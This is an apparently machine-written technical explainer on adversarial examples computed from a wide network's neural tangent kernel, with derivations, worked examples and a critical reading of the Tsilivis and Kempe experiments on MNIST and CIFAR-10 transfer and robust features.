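# Adversarial Examples Made from a Network's Tangent Kernel: How They Transfer and What That Says About Shared Robust Features

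## Adversarial examples, tangent kernels and the meaning of a robust feature

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, bounded perturbation so that a model misclassifies it. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, an attacker alters a photograph of a car so slightly that a person can barely see the change, and a network that classified the original correctly labels the altered version an airplane. Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model, the source, fools a second model, the target, even when the target started from different random weights or has a different architecture.

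Under certain conditions, a neural network behaves like a kernel machine, a much simpler predictor that compares each new input with the training examples. An attacker can compute adversarial perturbations from the kernel machine alone, but only some of them fool the network. When one does, do the kernel machine and the network rely on the same features of the image?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument for answering yes. In this account, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can flip. Any two models are likely to learn similar patterns of this kind, so a perturbation that flips them for one model also flips them for the other. The argument infers shared patterns from the fact that adversarial examples transfer, so it is only as strong as the case against other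 causes of transfer. It also depends on the meaning of "feature", which has two competing definitions in this literature, and of "same", which can mean at least three things.

### Attacks, transfer and adversarial training

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label and $x + \delta$ is the perturbed input. Most work on images bounds the perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. This allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. They used a much larger bound, $\epsilon = 0.3$, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

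Inside the bound, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right)$$

The sign appears because the $\ell_\infty$ bound limits each pixel separately. If the loss is roughly linear near $x$, the best attack moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and clips any pixel that leaves the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed inputs that a model still classifies correctly, and a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack and $\epsilon$ are also reported.

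Adversarial training is the strongest known defense, at least empirically. Each training step computes adversarial examples against the current network, usually with PGD, and updates the weights on them. In effect, this minimizes the worst loss within the allowed range around each image, whereas standard training minimizes the loss at the image itself.

### Kernel regression as a weighted vote

A kernel $K(x, x')$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Given training inputs $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with labels $Y$, each +1 or −1, kernel regression predicts

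$$f(x) = K(x, X)\, K(X, X)^{-1}\, Y$$

Here $K(x, X)$ is the row of similarities between the new input and the training examples, and $K(X,X)$, the Gram matrix, is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. With $\alpha = K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, the formula becomes $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$. Each training example contributes its fixed coefficient $\alpha_i$ multiplied by its similarity to the new input, so examples that are more similar to the input count for more. The inverse of the Gram matrix corrects for similarities among the training examples and ensures that the machine reproduces every training label exactly.

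Suppose there are two training examples, labeled +1 and −1, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The coefficients are then 2 and −2. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second gets $2 \times 0.8 - 2 \times 0.6 = 0.4$, so the machine assigns it to the positive class.

### Where the tangent kernel comes from

A neural network $f(x; w)$ is a complicated function of its weights $w$, but for small changes from a starting point $w_0$ a first-order expansion approximates it:

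$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)^\top (w - w_0)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though still not in the input. Now let gradient descent with a very small learning rate $\eta$ reduce the squared error on the training set. The weights move according to $\dot w = \eta \sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))\, \nabla_w f(x_i)$, and by the chain rule the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, moves according to

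$$\dot f(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - f(x_i)), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top \nabla_w f(x')$$

This $K$ is the tangent kernel, or neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Two inputs are similar under it if pushing the same weights in the same direction would change the output at both. When training corrects the network's error on an example, it also moves the prediction at $x$ in the same direction, in proportion to the remaining error and to the similarity between the example and $x$.

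So far this is exact for any network under gradient flow, but its use is not obvious. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the difficulties: the kernel is a sum over every parameter, it changes as the weights change, and it depends on the random starting weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that these difficulties disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The kernel then converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its starting weights, and it does not change during training. They also checked this on finite networks, with ten random initializations at each of two widths. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had visibly grown in the network of width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

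With a constant kernel the equation for $\dot f$ has a closed-form solution. At training time $t$ the prediction is

$$f_t(x) = K(x, X)\, K(X, X)^{-1} \left(I - e^{-\eta K(X,X)\, t}\right) Y$$

As $t$ grows the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes ordinary kernel regression. It leaves something out, however. A network has a nonzero output $f_0$ before any training, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the complete solution, which includes the extra term

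$$f_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K(X,X)\,t}\right) f_0(X)$$

In the infinite-width limit, this term averages to zero over random initializations, so the short formula gives the mean prediction of many networks, not the prediction of any particular one. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore subtract a network's initial output before comparing the network with its kernel.

The term NTK can refer to either of two kernels, which must be kept separate when studying transfer. The infinite-width kernel depends only on the architecture, so it is available before training. An attacker who uses it (through a formula for the kernel's input gradient) needs the training data but none of the target's weights. The empirical kernel is the tangent kernel of an actual finite network at a given moment, so computing it requires that network's weights. It is less surprising when a perturbation made from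 a trained network's empirical kernel fools that same network, because the kernel already contains a good deal of information about what the network learned.

### Why the top eigenvectors come first

The closed-form solution also determines the order in which a wide network fits its training labels. The Gram matrix has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every training example, so we can think of it as a pattern over the training set. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error along each pattern shrinks independently, as $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$. The network therefore first fits the patterns with large eigenvalues, the "top" of the spectrum.

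In the two-example case, the Gram matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Because the examples are similar, raising the output at one also raises it at the other. The updates from the two examples therefore reinforce each other when both labels are +1 and partly cancel when the labels are opposite. Removing 90% of the error takes three times as long with opposite labels. More generally, the network learns patterns that give similar values to similar examples faster than patterns that have to tell them apart.

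On real data the eigenvalues are spread much more widely. For 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern was almost constant across the digits, so it does little to distinguish them, and the second takes about 42 times as long to fit. An eigenvalue determines only how fast the network learns a pattern. Whether the pattern helps on new images and whether it survives an attack must be tested separately. Tsilivis and Kempe study these questions by splitting the kernel's prediction into parts called features, one for each eigenvector.

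### The kernel regime and the feature-learning regime

Training is in the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, if the tangent kernel hardly changes from start to finish, and in the feature-learning regime if it changes substantially. The best-known way to reach the kernel regime is to make the network very wide, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that essentially any parametric model can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by an explicit scale factor. An infinitely wide network can be in either regime, depending on the relationship between its initialization scale, learning rate and width, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

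Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps and found that the relative change in the empirical kernel fell roughly in proportion to one over the width. This supports the theory, but the problems were small. Networks that people deploy tend to fall outside the kernel regime, at least early in training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) followed the data-dependent kernel of nonlinear deep networks through training. Building on that work, *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. The kernel first changes rapidly to fit the data, then stays nearly fixed while the network trains almost like a linear model on top of it.

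To study the stages separately, Loo and colleagues stop ordinary training at some epoch $t$ and continue with a linearized network, in which the first-order expansion around the weights $w_t$ replaces the network:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f(x; w_t) + \nabla_w f(x; w_t)^\top (w - w_t)$$

The centered network is the same model without the term $f(x; w_t)$. Its output starts at zero, so its predictions come from the kernel at epoch $t$ and the training that follows, and the first stage can affect them only through that kernel.

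People disagree about whether networks in the kernel, or lazy, regime have features, though the name "feature-learning regime" for the alternative might suggest that they have none. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* argues that nothing happening inside a lazy network affects how it learns, so the regime cannot capture the crux of deep learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) counters that one can define features for the lazy regime that evolve during training. Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that each hidden unit changes less as width grows, while the units' collective change remains significant. The dispute matters less for robustness than it seems to, because a kernel machine certainly contains functions that predict the label, and an attacker can exploit them whether training shaped them or they came from the architecture.

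### Two definitions of a robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $\phi$ from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, they call a feature $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot \phi(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation stays positive after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

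$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot \phi(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label, but a small adversarial perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation. Standard training doesn't penalize a network for using such features, since they reduce the loss as well as any others.

Tsilivis and Kempe keep the structure of the definition but replace correlation with accuracy. They treat the sign of $\phi(x)$ as a classifier, measure how often it matches the label, and call the feature useful if it beats guessing the most common class. Its robustness $\gamma$ is its accuracy under attack. One reason for the change is that accuracy extends naturally to problems with more than two classes. The two definitions can disagree, however. Suppose a feature has the correct sign and the value 3 on a tenth of the inputs, and the wrong sign and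 the value 0.1 on the rest. The average of $y \cdot \phi(x)$ is then 0.21, so the feature correlates with the label, but its sign is correct only 10% of the time.

The larger difference is the threshold. Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack stays bounded away from zero. With two balanced classes, a feature that is right 80% of the time on clean images and 20% of the time under attack therefore counts as robust, even though it does worse under attack than a coin toss. If the feature only takes the values +1 and −1, its correlation with the label under attack is −0.6, and Ilyas and colleagues would call it non-robust. The weaker threshold is useful for separating features that an adversary can defeat completely from those that retain some accuracy. But finding many "robust" features of this kind in a model does not imply that a classifier could safely use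 them. A feature would be safe to use only if it still predicted the label better than guessing while under attack.

Neither definition specifies where to find features. In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a network's penultimate layer as its features, while Tsilivis and Kempe derive theirs from the kernel's eigenvectors. The criterion for "useful" may also be too weak. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that helping with one classification task does not make a feature useful in general, and proposes testing whether non-robust features alone can support good representations.

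An adversarial example does not have to exploit a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings, including an experiment in which networks learn from relabeled adversarial images, do not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

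### What two models can share

If a perturbation transfers from a kernel machine to a network, or from one network to another, one might conclude that the two models "share features". This could mean that they compute the same function, that their outputs respond to the same changes in the input, or that they represent the input internally in the same way. These claims differ in strength, and transfer does not support them equally.

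*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that attacks on a model's internal representation need not transfer to another model, even when attacks on the input do. The first model computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation, a vector with $H$ entries, and $w$ is a final layer of weights. The second model has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the final weights $Q^\top w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrices cancel, so the two models give identical outputs on every input, and any input perturbation that fools one also fools the other. But if $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first model's representation is as likely to help the second model as to harm it when applied to the second model's representation. The typical size of its effect there is only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$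 of its effect on the first model, or around 3.5% when $H = 512$.

Perturbations can therefore transfer perfectly between models whose internal representations do not align at all. The features in this example can still be called shared in a looser sense, because the second model's activations are linear mixtures of the first's. This holds only because the construction made $Q$ linear. Two models could compute the same function in less closely related ways, and perturbations of the input would still transfer perfectly.

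Having similar input gradients around a set of test images is a weaker condition than computing the same function, because the models can still behave differently elsewhere. Models that agree on the labels of clean test images can differ in both their gradients and their functions. In the supplement to their paper, Tsilivis and Kempe report that wide two-layer networks trained from different random seeds all had loss gradients very close to the kernel's. These gradients agreed even though the networks' individual hidden units must have stayed near their different random starting values, since weights barely move in the kernel regime.

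Adversarial examples can transfer even when the two networks' gradients don't agree closely. Suppose the source's gradient has the same sign as the target's on 60% of the pixel values and the opposite sign on the rest, and all entries of the target's gradient have the same magnitude. To first order, an FGSM perturbation from the source then raises the target's loss by a fifth as much as the target's own FGSM perturbation of the same size would. That can be enough to change the target's prediction on an image it classifies by a small margin.

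## Attacking a wide two-layer network through its kernel

In the kernel regime, the architecture and the training data are enough to predict a trained network's output. Tsilivis and Kempe asked whether this information is also enough to predict its adversarial examples. They computed perturbations from the infinite-width kernel, without using any network's weights, and applied them to wide two-layer networks at many points during training. The perturbations were about as effective as one-step attacks computed from the networks themselves.

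### From the kernel's prediction to a perturbation

Kernel regression outputs a real number, but an attack needs a classification loss to increase. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore treat the kernel's output as a logit, a number that the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns into the probability of the positive class. If $\hat y = (y+1)/2$ is the label rewritten as 0 or 1, the cross-entropy loss of the prediction at training time $t$ is

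$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat y \log \sigma(f_t(x)) - (1-\hat y)\log\left(1 - \sigma(f_t(x))\right)$$

The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which cancels the denominators that come from the logarithms. This leaves

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \left(\sigma(f_t(x)) - \hat y\right)\nabla_x f_t(x)$$

The factor in front is a single number. Since the sigmoid always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor is negative when $y = +1$ and positive when $y = -1$, so its sign is $-y$. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and the attack becomes

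$$\tilde x = x - y\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x f_t(x)\right)$$

The perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the kernel's output for a positive example and raises it for a negative one. The model's confidence changes the size of the loss gradient but not the perturbation. Any other loss that falls as $y f_t(x)$ rises would give the same one-step attack. The supplement also derives the formula without a classification loss, by expanding the kernel's prediction to first order in the perturbation and pushing that prediction toward the decision boundary.

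The gradient itself is a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\, \nabla_x K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha(t) = K(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K(X,X)t}\right)Y$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i(t)$ are the same for every input, so an attacker computes them once. For each new image, the attacker then needs only the derivatives of the image's similarities to the training examples. To first order, the attack changes the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The paper calls the attack optimal because no other perturbation within the bound changes the output more to first order.

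### Several classes

With $k$ classes, the kernel machine has one output $f_r$ per class. Its training targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities $p_r = e^{f_r}/\sum_s e^{f_s}$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be written as

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{r \neq y} p_r \left(\nabla_x f_r - \nabla_x f_y\right)$$

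The attack again moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of this gradient. But the gradient now combines several directions, one for each wrong class, weighted by the probabilities. Unlike in the binary case, the perturbation therefore depends on the outputs as well as on their gradients.

In practice the weights are nearly equal, because the regression targets are close together. If the ten outputs for a digit match their targets exactly, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 23% and each wrong class 8.5%. The attack then raises all nine wrong outputs about equally, relative to the correct one. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive a variant that gives all wrong classes equal weight, and another that concentrates on the wrong class whose output a perturbation of the allowed size can raise the most relative to the correct class. They report little difference in practice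 between these variants and the cross-entropy attack.

### What the attacker has to know

These formulas contain no trained weights. The architecture determines $K$, and the training set supplies $X$ and $Y$. The formulas also depend on the training time $t$, but an attacker who assumes that training ran to completion can drop the exponential. If the architecture has no closed-form kernel, the attacker can average the empirical kernels of a few freshly initialized networks and compute the gradient of that average by automatic differentiation.

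Attackers who cannot see a model's weights normally query the model many times or train a substitute for it. The kernel attack needs no queries. The paper also calls it "training-free", which is true in that the attacker runs no gradient descent on a network. But the attacker still has to fit a substitute model by solving a system of equations for its coefficients, with one unknown per training example. The Gram matrix has 100 million entries for 10,000 images and would have a trillion for a million images.

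The formula uses the correct label $y$, although Tsilivis and Kempe remark that the attacker needs no labels for the test images. The attacker could, for example, substitute the class that the kernel machine predicts, which gives the same binary perturbation whenever the prediction is correct.

Access to the full training set is a much stronger requirement. An attacker who has the training set and the architecture could train a copy of the network from a different random seed and attack that. In this experiment the copy would probably have worked just as well, since networks from different seeds had almost the same loss gradients. The kernel attack is therefore more interesting as a theoretical result than as a practical threat. It shows that one can calculate a wide network's adversarial examples before training starts, so these examples cannot depend on quirks of one set of trained weights.

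### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

The networks in the experiment have $m$ hidden units and, for two classes, a single output:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max(w_r \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each output weight $a_r$ is randomly set to +1 or −1. Training adjusts only the input weights $w_r$, whose entries are initially drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01.

We can work out this network's tangent kernel by hand. Hidden unit $r$ is active on $x$ if $w_r \cdot x$ is positive. The gradient of the output with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if the unit is active and zero otherwise. In the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$, each unit that is active on both inputs contributes $x \cdot x'/m$, and the others contribute nothing. The empirical kernel is therefore $x \cdot x'$ multiplied by the fraction of units active on both inputs.

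If the angle between the inputs is $\theta$, in radians, a random unit is active on both with probability $1/2 - \theta/2\pi$. As the width grows, the fraction approaches this probability, and the kernel becomes

$$K(x,x') = \left(\frac12 - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right) x \cdot x'$$

The starting scale of 0.01 does not affect the fraction of units active on both inputs, because only the sign of $w_r \cdot x$ decides whether a unit is active. At finite width, this fraction varies slightly between random initializations. For inputs 60 degrees apart, its expected value is one third, and the typical error is about 4.5% of that value at width 1,000 and 1.4% at width 10,000. At both widths, the networks in the experiment therefore start with kernels close to the infinite-width kernel.

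### A two-point example

Take two training points in the plane, each at distance 1 from the origin. The first is at 0 degrees with label +1, and the second is at 60 degrees with label −1. Each has similarity 1/2 to itself, and their similarity to each other is $(1/2 - 1/6) \times 1/2 = 1/6$. Solving for the coefficients gives 3 and −3, so the fully trained kernel machine predicts

$$f(x) = 3K(x,x_1) - 3K(x,x_2)$$

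A test point at 20 degrees, also at distance 1, has the correct label +1. It is closer to the positive training point, and the output is about 0.36, so the machine classifies it correctly. The gradient of the output there is about (1.03, −1.78). With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the attack subtracts 0.15 from the first coordinate and adds 0.15 to the second.

| | Original point | Perturbed point |
|---|---|---|
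| Coordinates | (0.94, 0.34) | (0.79, 0.49) |
| Angle | 20° | about 32° |
| Similarity to the +1 example | 0.418 | 0.325 |
| Similarity to the −1 example | 0.298 | 0.346 |
| Output | 0.36 | −0.06 |

By symmetry, the decision boundary is at 30 degrees, so the perturbed point falls just beyond it and the machine classifies it as negative. The first-order estimate of the new output is $0.36 - 0.15 \times (1.03 + 1.78) \approx -0.06$, which is close to the actual value. Any $\epsilon$ above about 0.127 would have changed the classification.

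A perturbation of 0.15 is large enough to notice when the coordinates are below 1. Images are easier to attack because they have many more coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, an attack could cancel an output of 0.36 if the gradient's entries averaged just 0.004 in absolute value, compared with the average of 1.2 needed in the two-point example.

In this example, the attack would also be the same at any stage of training. The labels (1, −1) form an eigenvector of the Gram matrix, so a partly trained kernel machine's output is the fully trained one's multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which leaves the signs of the gradient unchanged. With thousands of training images, the labels combine many eigenvectors that the network fits at different speeds, so the perturbation changes during training.

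The example also shows that transfer may not require two models to share a kernel. If we replace the tangent kernel with the plain inner product $x \cdot x'$, the machine becomes a linear classifier. The coefficients become 2 and −2, and the gradient becomes (1, −1.73). Its signs are the same, so the attack is identical, and it fools the linear classifier too. With two symmetric training points, the two models have the same boundary and nearly the same gradient at the test point.

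### The experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks of widths 1,000 and 10,000 on two tasks, using three random seeds. One task was to classify all ten MNIST digits, and the other was to distinguish cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They minimized the squared error by gradient descent on the whole training set at once, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 epochs. The perturbation bounds were again 0.3 on MNIST and $8/255$ on CIFAR-10.

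They then compared the network with the kernel at matching points in training. They measured the cosine similarity between the two loss gradients at the same image, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also measured the network's robust accuracy under two attacks, the kernel's perturbation and an FGSM perturbation computed from the network.

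Kernel time and training epochs use different units, so to compare them the researchers aligned the two by hand at epoch 1,000 and assumed they were proportional everywhere else, as the theory predicts. Good agreement near epoch 1,000 is therefore partly a result of the alignment. Agreement at epoch 100 or epoch 100,000 is a better test, because a single conversion factor has to work over the whole range.

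The researchers also subtracted the network's initial output before measuring anything. This is the right choice for testing the theory, but a real attacker would face the complete network, and the initial output may not be negligible. With these starting weights, its typical size is 0.7% of the Euclidean length of the input, regardless of the network's width. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 might have a length of around 28, giving an initial output of about 0.2, while the labels are +1 and −1. The reported figures may slightly overstate how well the attack would work on the complete network.

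On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity stayed between roughly 0.86 and 0.96 throughout training. On MNIST it varied more, between roughly 0.70 and 1.00.

If we make the simplifying assumption that the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated normal random numbers with mean zero, we can convert these similarities into attack strength. To first order, the cosine similarity then equals the increase in the network's loss from the kernel's perturbation divided by the increase from the network's own FGSM perturbation. A similarity of 0.86 would thus make the kernel attack 86% as strong as the white-box attack, which uses the network's weights.

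The accuracy measurements fit this estimate. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was at most about 60% early in training and fell to 0% by the end, along similar curves for the two attacks. On MNIST, it was already about 2% or lower under both attacks at epoch 100 and stayed there.

The MNIST accuracies are little help in judging which attack is stronger, because with $\epsilon = 0.3$ both attacks defeat the network almost completely, and a considerably weaker attack might have done so too. The same is true at the end of training on CIFAR-10. The results from earlier in CIFAR-10 training are the most informative, because the network still classified some perturbed images correctly and the two attacks could have produced different accuracies. A smaller $\epsilon$ would have allowed the same comparison on the fully trained networks.

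Recent theory also associates longer training with less robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies wide networks in the kernel regime. It proves that their worst-case error under perturbation diverges if they fit the training data exactly with the minimum-norm solution, while stopping training early gives the best error rate that any method can achieve. The theorem concerns regression with a fixed input dimension, so it doesn't directly explain the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 during training.

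### How far the result extends

We would expect this transfer from the theory alone. In the kernel regime, the network's output minus its initial output is approximately the kernel's prediction, and if two functions are close enough, the same perturbations will fool both. But two functions can have almost equal values on every image and quite different gradients, so it was worth checking experimentally that the gradients also agree at widths of 1,000 and 10,000.

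This also limits what we can conclude from the result about shared features. The network and the kernel machine compute nearly the same function, which is the strongest sense of sharing discussed earlier. But the architecture and the training data determine that function, through a kernel that training hardly changes, so we can explain the transfer completely without supposing that two models independently discovered the same patterns in images. We can still split the kernel's prediction into robust and non-robust parts using the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, and this split also describes the wide network if it computes nearly the same function.

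Outside the kernel regime, training moves a network's kernel far from its starting point, so there is no general reason to expect the initial kernel to predict the trained network's gradients. Attacks made from initial kernels fail on ResNets. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) calls it an open question whether the kernel regime is relevant to the networks people use in practice.

The experiment is narrow even within the kernel regime. Each target had exactly the architecture that the kernel describes, and the kernel machine used the same training images as the network. We therefore can't tell from this result whether an attacker with different images of cars and airplanes would succeed.

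The experiment also did not test transfer between architectures. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the kernels might explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different depths, because the kernel of a fully connected network with $l$ layers is a fairly simple function of the formulas for $l-1$ layers. This is plausible, and in the two-point example the same attack worked even on a linear classifier, but that depended on the symmetry of the two training points. With thousands of images, a different kernel also changes all the coefficients $\alpha_i$, and two related kernel formulas could still produce quite different input gradients. One could test the conjecture by computing perturbations from the two-layer kernel and applying them to wide networks with three, four or five layers.

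The comparison with white-box attacks has a similar gap, since the experiment's white-box attack was FGSM and not the stronger PGD. The paper argues that if the gradients are similar enough, the kernel can imitate any gradient-based attack. But PGD takes its later gradients at images it has already perturbed, so the gradients would have to agree there too. The theory predicts that they would for a sufficiently wide network. In their closing remarks, Tsilivis and Kempe call for an in-depth study of the attack's effectiveness across architectures, kernels and datasets.

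No such study seems to have appeared. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) list only one other prevailing attack based on the tangent kernel, which alters training images instead of test images. They also describe the perturbations of Tsilivis and Kempe as almost equal to PGD and able to fool other types of models. The wide-network experiment supports neither claim, because it compared the kernel attack with FGSM and tested it only on the architecture the kernel was derived from.

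Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead built kernel machines from trained networks, using approximate empirical kernels. The machines' predictions correlated consistently with those of the original networks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT-base. This extends the kernel approximation to much more realistic networks, but calculating those kernels requires the trained weights, which the infinite-width attack did not need.

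## Splitting the kernel's prediction into robust and non-robust features

A wide network computes nearly the same function as its kernel machine, so splitting the kernel's prediction into parts also splits the network's. Tsilivis and Kempe split the prediction into one function for each eigenvector of the Gram matrix and treat each function as a feature. They can then attack each feature separately and check whether it still predicts the label. Features with large eigenvalues are usually the most robust. Part of the reason is geometric, as a linear example shows.

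### One function for each eigenvector

We can write the Gram matrix as $K(X,X) = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top$, where each eigenvector $v_i$ has length 1. Inverting the matrix only replaces each $\lambda_i$ with $1/\lambda_i$, so the fully trained prediction becomes a sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, K(x,X)\, v_i\, \left(v_i^\top Y\right)$$

The last factor, $v_i^\top Y$, is a number that measures how closely the pattern $v_i$ matches the labels. The rest of the formula extends the pattern from the training set to a new input. On the training examples, this part returns the pattern exactly, so the feature's values there are $v_i$ multiplied by $v_i^\top Y$. At time $t$ in training, each feature is also multiplied by $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so features with large eigenvalues reach their final size first.

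The gradient splits in the same way, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The two-class formula for the loss gradient applies to each feature as well as to the whole prediction, which gives

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y) = \sum_i a_i\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f^{(i)}(x),y), \qquad a_i = \frac{\sigma(f(x)) - \hat y}{\sigma(f^{(i)}(x)) - \hat y}$$

The numerator and denominator always have the same sign, so every weight $a_i$ is positive. The attack on the full model therefore pushes against each feature's correct answer, weighting some features more than others.

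This decomposition applies to the gradient but not exactly to the perturbation, because FGSM takes the sign of the total gradient at each pixel. A feature with a small gradient at a pixel has no influence there if the other features outweigh it. With more than two classes, the loss gradient does not split as cleanly, because the softmax probabilities depend on all the features together.

Individual features are also not always well defined. If two eigenvalues are equal, we can rotate their eigenvectors into each other without changing the Gram matrix, so only the sum of the two features is fixed. If they are nearly equal, a slightly different training sample can mix the features.

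### A four-point example

Take the plain inner product as the kernel and four training points in the plane. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are then 16, 0.12, 0 and 0. Two are zero because the points lie in a plane, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse, and we use the pseudo-inverse, which skips the zero eigenvalues. The formula gives the two features $0.25x_1$ and $5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates:

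| Point | Label | $0.25x_1$ | $5x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0.1) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−2, −0.1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| (2, −0.3) | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The feature $0.25x_1$, which belongs to the eigenvalue 16, has the wrong sign on the last point and is 75% accurate. The feature $5x_2$ is 100% accurate, and so is the full model.

Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.32. The first coordinate of every point is 2 or −2, so its sign cannot change and $0.25x_1$ keeps its 75% accuracy. The second coordinate is always within 0.3 of zero, so the attacker can reverse its sign on all four points and reduce the accuracy of $5x_2$ from 100% to 0%. The full model's accuracy also falls to 0%, because the attack can change its output by $0.32 \times (0.25 + 5) = 1.68$ and the output only has to change by 1.

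Tsilivis and Kempe would call $5x_2$ a useful, non-robust feature. Goh had already studied such features in linear models in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). The kernel decomposition lets researchers look for them in networks.

A smaller attack on the same points shows that a sum of features can be less robust than the features themselves. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, $0.25x_1$ still has 75% accuracy and $5x_2$ has 25%, because it still classifies the last point correctly. But the full model already gets every point wrong. On the last point, $0.25x_1$ has the wrong sign and outweighs the margin that $5x_2$ has left.

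### Why small eigenvalues tend to go with fragility

A feature is fragile if its output changes quickly compared with its typical size. On the $n$ training examples, the root-mean-square value of feature $i$ is $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt n$. With a linear kernel, the length of its gradient is $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the typical distance from a training example to the point where the feature changes sign:

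$$\text{typical distance} = \sqrt{\lambda_i / n}$$

In the example this is 2 for $0.25x_1$ and about 0.17 for $5x_2$, with the attacker's 0.32 in between.

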